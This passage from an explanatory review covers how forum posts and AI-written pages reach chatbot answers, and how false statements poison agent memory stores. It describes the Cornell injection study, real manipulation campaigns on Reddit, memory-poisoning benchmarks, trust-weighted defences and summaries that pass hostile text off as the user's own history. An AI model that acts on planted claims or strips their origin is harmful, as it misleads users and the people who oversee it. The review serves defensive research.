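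Something similar had happened a year earlier. The marketing agency Stan Ventures describes a study of 230,000 prompts by the software company Semrush, in which ChatGPT began to cite both Reddit and Wikipedia much less around 11 September 2025. One analyst thought the likely reason was that Google had stopped letting outside services fetch 100 search results at once. Reddit threads often appear far down that list. If he was right, a technical decision at Google changed which sources ChatGPT cited, without anyone judging those sources.

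Reddit still appears in some answers. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) records a case in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name, going back 3,650 days, and took six of its eight citations from it. According to a summary by the marketing agency Relevant Audience, the question concerned Whatnot, an online marketplace whose sellers share practical knowledge in a single subreddit. Reddit was cited much less in a second case, about live chat software, where vendors' documentation and comparison sites compete with it. Mohanadasan guesses that a forum is still cited over other sources when it is the best one available, which is plausible but based on only two searches.

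Brandlight's breakdown by industry supports this idea less than one might expect. Across all the AI systems it tracked, Reddit citations fell by 81% for personal insurance and only 13% for consumer goods. But of the three industries measured within ChatGPT, consumer goods had the steepest fall in Reddit's share, at 95%. The smaller overall drop for consumer goods must therefore come from the other systems.

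Such shifts also happen outside forums. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT citations fell by up to 90% for major publishers whose Google rankings were stable. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website in successive fortnights. Counts taken two weeks apart shared 40% of their variation, and counts taken ten weeks apart shared only 14%. An agent that filled its store in July may therefore have used quite different sources from one that did so in September, and only a record made at the time would show which sources each used.

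A fall in citations also does not remove whatever a model learned from forums in training. In *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*, Mohanadasan separated the brands that ChatGPT included in its first search from those that appeared only in the results. The first group appeared in 68.9% of the final answers and the second in 2.1%. These figures do not show that the model learned the names from Reddit, and citation counts could not show that either.

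### The Cornell study

Zhang and colleagues tested whether someone who can only post a comment on a public page could change what a research agent recommends. They used three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The 176 questions covered 11 topics, with many rewordings of each.

They first ran the agents normally, recorded which pages came back, and found that the same few user-written pages kept turning up. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved some user-written page for two or more different questions, and OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions. This repetition helps an attacker, who cannot predict the searches an agent will write but does not need to if a page appears for nearly any wording.

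For the attack, the researchers placed their own software between the agent and the search engine. The software changed the results only when a search returned a page they had chosen, adding about 13 words of praise for an invented product or business to the short extract the agent received. The researchers put no false text on the live web.

| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
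|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited it | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The same, counting only runs where the page came back | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The third row is the first row multiplied by the last. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of generated reports that cite the attacker's text, but those figures are from the last row. Of all the reports, 22–37% named the product.

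The agents often cited the altered page without naming the product, so even in this experiment citations were a poor measure of influence. The results also varied by subject. When searches returned the altered page, 45–100% of reports on roadside assistance named the invented company, compared with 0–30% for an invented cryptocurrency. The attack never got started for weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-written page recurred in the searches.

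In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and three threads per topic ended with a longer false passage. The false text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of reports still named the product. In a third test, Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and similar substances. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 99 of the questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named a compound that does not exist.

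The researchers chose each page from records of the agents' own searches. A real attacker might not have those records and would have to guess from an ordinary search engine. The researchers also did not test how long a planted comment would stay up before moderators removed it. However, they made the attack harder by putting the false text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

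404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presents the result as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. For OpenAI's and Google's products, Zhang and colleagues only counted citations, because an attack would have meant publishing falsehoods where real people could find them. OpenAI Deep Research cited three user-written pages in 176 reports, while Gemini Deep Research cited 623. Falsehoods planted on such pages may therefore rarely reach OpenAI Deep Research, though it could have read pages that it did not cite.

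Simple defences did poorly. The false text was more fluent than real comments, so a filter for strange wording would have removed real comments instead. Blocking all eight platforms stopped the attack, and Co-STORM's average score from an automatic grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The abstract describes blocking as harmful to quality, but these scores are weak evidence of that. However, the grader mostly measured how well the model wrote, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that its scores would reflect the loss of first-hand experience.

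### Manipulation of live sites

People are already trying to influence chatbots this way outside the laboratory. In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators said companies selling these products had been covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the material. The moderators were well placed to see the posts, but not to tell whether any chatbot repeated them.

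Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes this kind of stealth marketing as a problem across Reddit. OpenAI and Google's parent company both have deals to use Reddit's content, which gives marketers a clear reason to attempt it.

The best evidence that a planted falsehood reached an answer concerns a group that wanted attention rather than sales. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a subreddit, founded in January 2026, whose members post invented stories for AI systems to absorb. In one story, Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June and the vice president's bite confers superpowers. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary reported the death as fact to people who asked whether Trump was dead, and left out everything that marked the story as a joke. The error appears to have since been corrected. Reddit took no action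 against the group because it regards the posts as satire, and a human reader of the full story would probably agree.

One absurd claim in one product shows that a forum post can become a confident answer outside a simulation, but it is not enough to estimate a success rate.

Some campaigns build whole websites instead. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a supposed American think tank whose site published about a hundred unsigned reports in nine days. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid through subcontractors. The aim was apparently to make chatbots argue Israel's side. The attempt cost nearly a million dollars, but the article gives no evidence that it changed any chatbot's answers.

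Invented material can stay on a wiki for a long time, even when it wasn't written with AI in mind. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

### Errors without an attacker, and knowledge found nowhere else

Much of the bad information on forums is out of date. Coding agents have good reason to consult Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, examined answers that readers had described as obsolete in comments. Only 20.5% had ever been updated, and 58.4% were probably already obsolete when posted. Favoring recent answers, as with the sorting by date that helped in Murshed's test, would do little about those. The study covered only answers whose problems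 readers had noticed, so it doesn't show what share of all answers is out of date.

Copying makes this worse, as it does in protein databases. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2019) traced 153 pieces of code on the site to the open-source projects they came from. In 100 cases, the project had since changed the code but the copy had stayed the same. Ten of the outdated copies contained faults that made them harmful to reuse.

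Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. ChatGPT's ten-year search window in the Whatnot case would include posts nearly that old.

An agent that avoided informal text would lose a lot of useful information. The Whatnot sellers' forum may be the only public account of how selling there works in practice. Threads about cancelling a subscription describe what happened when people tried, which the company has little reason to publish. The comment about PostgreSQL is another example, since a project's maintainers may mention a change in a thread weeks before anyone updates the documentation. The alternative to a forum is also often not impartial. When ChatGPT answered the home internet questions, the alternative was usually the website of a company selling home internet.

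An agent can rarely apply Wikipedia's exceptions for self-published text, because it usually can't identify a comment's author. But it can record the claim as one person's report, with the date and thread, which keeps the useful information without presenting it as fact.

### AI-written pages as sources

Chatbots sometimes cite pages written by language models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary user interfaces. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified about 16% of the distinct sources cited as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. The figure depends on the detector's accuracy. An AI-generated page can be correct, but its claims may also come from another AI-generated page.

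An AI-written encyclopedia would close that loop especially efficiently because it looks like a reference work. The main example is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then ChatGPT's latest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen test questions. The newspaper chose the questions, so the test shows that ChatGPT used Grokipedia as a source but not how often it does so for ordinary users.

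*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Grokipedia's pages kept largely the same account of who did what to whom, but used more moralising language and emphasised conflict more. The amount of rewriting depended more on how prominent the topic was, with heavier rewriting for prominent topics, than on how a page used references. In database terms, many of Grokipedia's pages are derived entries, so an agent that finds the same claim in both encyclopedias may count one source as two. If a Wikipedia editor later relies on a chatbot that cited Grokipedia, the claim will return to Wikipedia with an extra reference.

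## Experiments with false statements in agent memory

In the Cornell study, a false comment could affect only the report for which the agent had just retrieved it, but a false statement that an agent saves can affect every later task that retrieves it. Karunanidhi measured how much of its usefulness a knowledge store keeps when somebody adds plain false statements to it.

### Accuracy after 360 false entries

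The experiment used LongMemEval, a public test that hides the answers to questions about a user in roughly 50 chat sessions. The memory software saved each exchange between user and assistant as one entry, with about 250 entries in each question's own store. It retrieved the 15 highest-ranked entries and passed them to a language model, which had to answer from those entries alone or say that they did not contain the answer. The model correctly answered 85.0% of a random sample of 120 questions.

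For each question, another model then wrote three short exchanges asserting a plausible wrong answer, such as the wrong number of Spotify playlists. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of all the entries. They contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi made no attempt to tune them to the retrieval system. Accuracy fell to 30.0%. Dividing this by the normal accuracy gives the retained accuracy:

0.300 / 0.850 = 35%

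Most studies of attacks on memory instead report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If false entries crowd out the evidence and the agent says it doesn't know, this rate is zero even though the store has become useless. The rate also doesn't measure how much accuracy a defence loses when nobody is attacking. Retained accuracy covers both, but it treats a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance as equally bad, although the wrong answer will usually do more harm.

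The software can also use an entry's trust level when it ranks results. Karunanidhi tested this at two strengths, with the false entries marked as untrusted and the genuine conversations as internal.

| Setting | Accuracy | Retained accuracy | False share of retrieved entries | Questions with a false entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false entries | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False entries, trust ignored | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
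| False entries, trust weight 0.15 | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| False entries, trust weight 0.35 | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

Each store contained only three false entries. When the software ignored trust, 20% of the 15 entries it retrieved were false, so it retrieved all three for every question. Retrieving more entries would dilute the false ones, but even without an attack, going from 15 to 50 entries lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 61.3% on questions that combine information from several sessions, because the model counted irrelevant material.

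The attacker knew the questions in advance and placed three false entries on each one, so the attack was more concentrated than one would expect from the 1.2% figure. The same share of honest mistakes would probably do less harm. An attacker who also tuned the entries to the retrieval system could probably do more damage.

### Why screening the text cannot detect falsity

Aegis, the software in the experiment, screens each new entry in four stages. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules that recognise typical hidden instructions, and sends suspicious or untrusted text to a language model for a verdict. It refused none of the 360 false entries.

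The filter blocked none of the false entries, although with all four stages it caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a standard test set. Its false-alarm rate on harmless text that contains suspicious words was 3.5%, compared with 42.8% for two rival detectors. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to the version without the language model, and that version caught only 62.0% of hidden instructions. When Karunanidhi loaded the genuine conversations for all 500 questions in LongMemEval, the filter refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges because they seemed to contain passwords.

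Improving a filter that examines only the sentence would not solve the problem, because the same sentence can be true for one user and false for another. If one user has 20 playlists and another has 15, "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" is false in the first user's store and true in the second's. The filter must treat both entries the same way, so it either blocks the true one or admits the false one.

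To do better, the filter needs information from outside the sentence, such as general knowledge, a record of where the sentence came from, or the other entries in the store. General knowledge is enough to reject the claim that Paris is in Germany, but it helps little with facts about one person or one software project, which are the facts an agent most needs to store.

Systems that score credibility from text have the same difficulty even on subjects of general knowledge. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a test with three misleading documents planted for each question. Most Wikipedia passages received high scores. Scores for the misleading documents varied widely, and some were as high as Wikipedia's, possibly because parts of those documents were correct.

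### How often agents save a false fact

Karunanidhi wrote the false entries straight into the store, whereas an outside attacker would first have to get an agent to save them. Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often this happens. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, set in everyday tasks such as reading files, email and web pages. After each task, a language model checks whether the planted content is in the agent's store. A related request in a new session then tests whether the stored content changes what the agent does.

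Most attacks in MPBench rely on commands, repetition, or invented records of past work. One class, the closest to false-fact poisoning, presents made-up information as ordinary knowledge. Dash and colleagues tried this class on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the same language model.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the made-up fact | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Of those saved, influenced a later session | 5.93% | 42.12% |
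| Both steps together | 0.5% | 27% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves new information much more freely than OpenClaw. It also puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when it decides to search. Hermes may well save more true facts too, but MPBench does not measure that.

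Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed for hidden instructions. The best caught 84.44% of the attacks with recognisable signals, such as commands and repetition, and 42.50% of those without. Even 42.50% is far higher than 0 out of 360. One likely reason is that some of the attacks supposedly without these signals still contain suspicious material. For example, one document describes entering login details at an outside address as standard procedure, which a detector can flag without checking whether the claim is true.

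Retraining one detector on attacks against memory raised its detection rate for the unmarked attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%. At that rate, an agent would lose about 53 of every 1,000 harmless facts it tried to save.

The results come from one language model, and in several kinds of task the agents received the planted text in a block labelled as external data rather than through a real tool. The gap between 0.5% and 27% is too large to dismiss, but neither figure is a good estimate for other agents.

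### How far trust can outweigh similarity

If false entries get into the store, ranking has to keep them away from the model. Aegis gives each entry a score that combines its similarity to the question, s, with a number for its trust level, t:

score = wₛs + wₜt + smaller terms

The weights wₛ and wₜ set the importance of similarity and trust. The smaller terms cover matters such as age, and the derivation assumes that they are equal for the entries compared. A true entry ranks above a false one if

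wₛs(true) + wₜt(true) > wₛs(false) + wₜt(false)

Moving the similarities to one side and dividing by wₛ gives

s(false) − s(true) < wₜ(t(true) − t(false)) / wₛ

The right-hand side is the largest lead in similarity that a difference in trust can offset. Aegis gives internal entries a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted entries a value of 0, a difference of 0.7.

| | Default setting | Raised setting |
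|---|---|---|
| Trust weight wₜ | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Similarity weight wₛ | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Largest lead that trust can overcome | 0.175 | 0.544 |

The false entries were more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was, by 0.32. This gap is well above 0.175, so the default setting hardly helped: it produced two more correct answers out of 120 than ignoring trust did, a difference easily explained by chance. False entries ranked first for only 87% of the questions, so their lead was probably smaller in some cases.

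At the raised setting, trust could outweigh the false entries' lead, and they almost never ranked first. However, retained accuracy reached only 56%. The model receives the top 15 entries, and these still included an average of 1.3 false entries per question.

The raised setting is also very strict. An untrusted entry needs a similarity 0.544 higher than an internal entry's to rank above it. If the internal entry has a similarity of 0.5, the untrusted one would need 1.044, which is impossible because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

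### When the answer itself is untrusted

In these tests, every untrusted entry was false and every internal entry was genuine. The trust level alone therefore revealed which entries were false, which it would not do in a real memory store. Karunanidhi ran two further tests to separate an entry's trust level from its truth.

| Untrusted entries | Accuracy with trust ignored | Accuracy with trust weight 0.35 |
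|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless, plus the 360 false entries | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The entries containing the answers, with no false entries | 0.858 | 0.042 |

In the first test, Karunanidhi marked as untrusted about a fifth of the entries that did not contain answers, then added the false entries. About 94% of the untrusted entries were therefore harmless. The higher trust weight still raised accuracy, to 0.700, compared with 0.475 when only false entries were untrusted.

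The extra gain came from an unrealistic feature of the test. None of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so pushing them out removed clutter without losing any answers. The benefit would be smaller in a store where some untrusted entries are useful, so 0.700 is an upper bound.

The second test covered the opposite extreme, with no attacker but with every entry that contained an answer untrusted. Correct answers fell from 103 to 5 out of 120, and the software retrieved none of the evidence for any question. In 96.2% of cases, the model responded that it could not answer. This is safer than inventing an answer, but the store was no longer useful.

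The same trust weight had let through more than one false entry per question in the earlier attack. It excluded all the genuine but untrusted evidence and only some of the false entries, because the false entries resembled the questions more closely. Forum comments written without an agent's future question in mind would be at a similar disadvantage.

A rough calculation shows when the higher weight is worth using. Let u be the share of questions whose answers depend on untrusted entries, and assume that accuracy on those questions is 0.042. If every question is under attack, overall accuracy is about

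0.475(1 − u) + 0.042u

This equals 0.300, the accuracy with trust ignored, when u is about 40%. The results from the test with mostly harmless entries give 58%. Below that range, the higher weight helps during an attack. But it also applies when there is no attack, and the store then loses the correct answer to each question that depends on untrusted evidence. If 10% of questions are like that, the store loses about 10% of its correct answers. Karunanidhi does not estimate the share of such questions for any deployed store.

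Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight in a sum of this kind would work well and suggests a quota for untrusted entries instead, but did not test one. The experiments only partly support the conclusion about weights, because they cover just two. A weight that could overcome a lead of slightly more than 0.32 might stop most of the false entries. How much genuine untrusted evidence remained would depend on how far it stood out from unrelated entries, which Karunanidhi does not report.

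*Forget to Improve* (2026) did find a workable range in another system, which penalizes entries of doubtful origin when deciding which to keep. Without the penalty, 79% of attacks succeeded. At a penalty weight of about 1, none did, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was highest. Accuracy declined only above a weight of 4, when the system began to discard useful entries. The attacks used injected instructions rather than plain false facts, so the two results do not contradict each other. How large a penalty a store can use without losing accuracy depends on how much of its useful knowledge comes from doubtful sources.

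Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis, and this is a reason for caution about the comparison in which Aegis does well against rival detectors. The affiliation matters less for the main findings, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own default setting. However, all the results come from one product, with one embedding model and one language model reading the entries.

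### Updating beliefs by the reliability of the source

A ranking determines which entries the model reads, but leaves the model to resolve any conflicts between them. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, a memory system that resolves conflicts inside the store. For each attribute, such as the database a project uses, Nous stores the possible values and a probability for each. Each new statement shifts these probabilities by an amount that depends on the statement's reliability, r, a number between 0 and 1.

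The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It assumes that the source asserts the true value with probability r and divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the wrong ones. Suppose there are two possible values and a source asserts A rather than B. The update is then

new odds of A = old odds of A × r / (1 − r)

where the odds of A are its probability divided by that of B.

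For example, suppose a store holds that a project uses MySQL with 90% probability and PostgreSQL with 10%, and someone then writes in a forum comment that the project uses PostgreSQL.

| Reliability of the comment | Odds multiplied by | New probability of PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.7% |

At a reliability of 0.2, the comment makes PostgreSQL less likely. With two possible values, a random guess is right half the time, so it makes sense to believe the opposite of what a source claims if it is right only 20% of the time. This approach suits a persistent liar but not a careless, honest forum, whose comments should have little effect or count slightly in favour of what they assert.

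Singh simulated an attacker who repeats a false value to replace a true one supported by four trusted statements. The false statements came through a channel with a trust level of 0.2.

| How the store chooses a value | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent value wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nous, with reliability judged from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
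| Nous, with reliability limited by the source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are attack success rates over 400 simulated trials for each combination. The zeros in the last row follow from the formula, which divides the odds of the false value by four for each false statement. After 50 false statements, the store therefore assigns the true value a higher probability than before. The trials confirm that the software applies the rule, but they add little evidence about how it would perform in use.

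The defence works against any number of false statements at trust levels up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. The update rule explains why it does not fail immediately above 0.5. For example, if each of the four trusted statements has a reliability of 0.9 and the two values start out equally likely, the odds in favour of the truth are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Fifty false statements at 0.52 shift the odds by a factor of about 55, which is too small to overturn them, but at 0.55 the factor is about 23,000, which is large enough.

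The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two possible values. For n values, each assertion multiplies the odds of the asserted value against all the others combined by

r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

This factor is 1 when r = 1/n. With ten possible databases, a random guess is right only 10% of the time, so a source with a reliability of 0.2 does better than guessing. Each of its statements multiplies the odds by 2.25, and enough repetitions would establish a false value. A fixed trust level that is safe for a yes-or-no question may therefore be unsafe for an attribute with many possible values.

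The rule also treats each statement as independent evidence. If an agent reads five copies of one forum comment, the update counts the comment five times. If the channel's trust level is above the neutral point, the copies can therefore look like corroboration.

### Why wording may lower trust but not raise it

Nous can estimate a claim's reliability from the way people phrase it. A language model gave confident statements an average reliability of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. Singh tested the estimates on 60 invented scenarios in which facts changed and some statements were false. Nous identified the current value every time in scenarios where confident statements were usually true. Choosing the newest statement gave the right value in 67% of these scenarios, and a language model that read all the statements was right in 90%.

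False statements can also sound confident. In one group of scenarios, where the false statements were confident and the true ones hedged, Nous was right 0% of the time, compared with 42% for choosing the newest statement. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative tone, the model rated their reliability at 0.96.

Singh therefore combines the two signals by taking the smaller one:

r = min(trust in the source, trust in the wording)

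A confident forum comment with a source trust of 0.2 stays at 0.2. A hedged remark by the user, whose source trust might be 0.9, falls to about 0.25. Wording can therefore lower trust but never raise it above the limit set by the source. A hedge lowers trust only if the store keeps it with the remark. The memory products in Kwon's tests removed hedges, so the user's remark would have stayed at 0.9.

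The limit on trust reduces accuracy when a low-trust source is right. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where there were few conflicting statements and 21% where there were many false ones. This drop is unavoidable under the update rule. When a fact has two possible values, a true statement from a channel with trust 0.3 multiplies the odds of the true value by 0.43, so repeating the correction makes the store less likely to accept it.

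Singh reproduced both effects in a small coding assistant. After a false web statement that a project had moved to the database MongoDB, Nous still answered correctly, but a simpler store that kept every statement did not. When the low-trust statement was a genuine correction, the results were reversed, because the update rule treats both kinds of statement the same way.

This kind of updating doesn't help with every sort of memory. On part of LoCoMo, a test built from long conversations, Nous did no better than a version that always kept the newest value. When a language model graded the answers, the version with full updating scored 69.6 and the simpler one 72.5. Their scores were almost equal on a stricter word-matching measure. People in these conversations seldom contradict each other, so the update has little to resolve. Updating would help most in stores that collect competing claims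 about the same fact, such as one filled from forums.

Singh assigned the trust levels in advance, and all the poisoning tests used invented data. The experiments therefore show what happens when the levels are right, but not how an agent could work them out. The defence also failed completely when a false statement arrived through a trusted tool. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* analyses this as one of the ways an entry's origin can be lost.

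### Tests on more models and larger stores

The broadest test of trust-weighted retrieval, *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), covers ten language models and 1,227 hand-checked cases in which planted entries could change an agent's later answer. About a fifth of the cases concern facts, and over half concern preferences. Some attacks use a single harmful entry, some combine several entries that look harmless separately, and others take effect only in a particular situation.

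| Defence | All cases | One harmful entry | Spread over several entries | Takes effect in a particular situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Ranking weighted by source | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Comparison with trusted entries | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |

The percentages show how often the agents gave the answer the attacker wanted. The weighted ranking multiplied each entry's relevance by a weight for its source, such as 0.7 for user input and 0.4 for tool output. It barely helped against attacks that used a single entry, probably because the agents retrieved three entries from fairly small stores. An entry with a reduced score can still reach the top three if few others match the question. An attack spread over several entries needs more than one of those places, which would explain why the weighting worked better against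 such attacks.

Aegis adds trust to similarity, whereas this system multiplies relevance by trust. The weak result against single entries therefore suggests that the problem with trust-weighted ranking extends beyond one formula or one company's product. However, Gao and colleagues chose the source weights by hand and tested only one set.

Comparing new entries with trusted ones did much better. The check flags a new entry if it covers the same subject as a trusted one but changes a detail such as an address, or if it uses words such as "replace". The trusted entries provide information that a filter for single sentences lacks. The check helps only if the store already has a trusted entry on the subject, and an honest announcement that a project has replaced MySQL with PostgreSQL would look equally suspicious.

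How a memory store searches can matter as much as how it treats sources. Gao and colleagues added 500 background entries to the memory product Mem0 and tested it with GPT-5. Single harmful entries succeeded in 11.78% of cases when Mem0 searched by similarity alone, and in 33.16% when it also matched keywords. A success rate measured with one search method therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate with another, even in the same product.

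In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems over 155 long runs of tasks. They planted instructions rather than false facts, so their success rates don't carry over to false-fact poisoning. But the instructions still had to be stored and retrieved. In runs within one area of work, one system retrieved planted text in 33% of later tasks and another in 90%. In longer runs that began with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the attack also made three of the systems worse at recalling those conversations. This damage would show up in a measure of retained accuracy but not in an attack success rate.

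In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 2.68 million passages, far more than any of the memory experiments. Their system screens new documents, ranks trusted sources higher and has three language models vote on the answer. Against a fixed set of planted documents, these defences reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. When the attacker adapted to the screening, the rate was 62% with the defences and 56% without them.

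The vote failed because all three models read the same retrieved documents, so their agreement did not corroborate their answers. In one test, agreement reached 0.96 while almost 99% of attacks succeeded. This result also suggests that the more favourable figures in the memory experiments are optimistic, since neither Karunanidhi's attacker nor Singh's adapted to the defence.

### What a store loses by refusing new claims

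A store could block nearly all these attacks by refusing every update, but its agents would then miss legitimate changes. When Gao and colleagues tested this policy, agents gave the attacker's answer in only 3.70% of cases. On tasks that depended on a legitimate update, such as a changed detail, their accuracy was 2.20%.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks would not have revealed the problem, because those tasks required only background information that was already in the store, and the check against trusted entries admitted that information automatically. Agents scored 93.71% with the check and 94.40% without any defence, but these scores are little evidence of how many honest updates the check would block. Measuring that requires testing it with true claims that contradict what the store already contains.

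In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed the sources behind AI answers for the public. They objected to 110 web sources, 87 as untrustworthy and the rest as irrelevant. More than a third of the web answers they examined cited at least one of these sources. Low trust in web pages is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a memory store that excluded all web pages would also lose the ones the experts did not object to.

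The experts could object to articles in the curated collection only for being out of date, so the study cannot show which collection was more reliable overall. They made that objection 18 times, which shows that a store limited to curated text would still need updates.

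## Proofs and tests on keeping the origin label through summaries and repetition

A trust level is useful only while it stays attached to its entry. Karunanidhi and Singh themselves set the trust levels in their experiments, so a planted falsehood kept the right label throughout. In ordinary use, an agent rewrites what it reads and passes it through tools, and the label can disappear.

### Three ways to lose the label

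When an agent rewrites a forum comment as a note, software that labels entries by author will treat the note as the agent's own knowledge, because the agent wrote it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when the instructions for writing memories do not ask for sources. In one set of tests, 99.0% of the summaries of hostile text presented it as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Only 8.3% of the attacks led to the unauthorised action, so counting only successful attacks would have missed nearly all of these misleading summaries.

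Agents without a memory feature have the same problem. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session eventually has to be summarized to fit the context window, and the summary covers everything in the session, including text from outside.

A trusted tool can also repeat outside text. A company's ticket system is a legitimate source, but its tickets contain whatever customers typed. If the store labels the ticket system as the origin, a customer's claim is recorded as if it came from the company.

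Several copies of a claim can also look like agreement between sources. If a store raises a claim's trust rating whenever another page repeats it, anyone can give the claim a high rating by posting it often enough.

A claim may keep its exact wording after the record of its origin is lost. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that checking the wording later cannot recover an origin that an earlier step discarded. Protein databases have the same problem when descriptions are copied without a link to the original record.

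### Fixing the label on arrival

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Yedidel Louck proposes to fix each entry's label when it arrives, based only on the channel: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. A sentence in the text such as "verified by the finance team" has no effect. An entry made from other entries inherits the least trusted label among its inputs:

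L(new entry) = min(L(input 1), L(input 2), …)

Under the same rule, a tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative tools and everything passed into the call is trusted. A page-fetching tool would not belong on that list, so the forum thread about PostgreSQL would stay untrusted.

An untrusted entry can still inform an answer, but it cannot authorise a consequential action by itself. Suppose the agent wants to change the reporting tool's database setting from MySQL to PostgreSQL. The software makes these checks:

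1. Identify the value that matters for security, which here is the new setting.
2. Look for untrusted entries that support this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, ask the user. An approval covers this one action with this exact value, and works only once.
5. Without an approval, block the action.

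More copies of the forum comment would not help, since none of them is a trusted source. Two trusted sources count separately only if they have different identities, belong to separate organisations or trust domains, and share no upstream data.

### Three theorems about a small model

Louck models writing, retrieval and action in the formal language TLA+ and uses a program to check every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two independent sources. It must never allow an entry of untrusted origin to authorise a consequential action without two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval.

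The theorems use the idea of malleability. Let D(x) be the label that a defence gives to entry x, and let τ be any combination of summarising, repeating through a tool and faking agreement. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

In other words, an attacker can raise an entry's label without the consent of anyone trusted. The three theorems are:

- **Insufficiency:** Any gate that decides from an entry's text, or from a derivation link inferred from the text, is malleable and can allow a forbidden action. The program found a three-step example in which the agent stores an untrusted entry, paraphrases it and acts on it.
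- **Necessity:** If the model does not fix labels at writing, it can reach a forbidden state.
- **Sufficiency:** If it does fix them, and requires two independent sources or an approval, none of the 3,270 reachable states violates the property.

Louck also extends the sufficiency result towards stores of any size. The program checked that no single step can break the property, and Louck shows by hand that this holds for any number of slots or sessions.

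In the model, the condition for acting is the same as the property to be proved, so the sufficiency result is not surprising. It is useful because it shows that no sequence of writes and paraphrases in the model can get around the condition.

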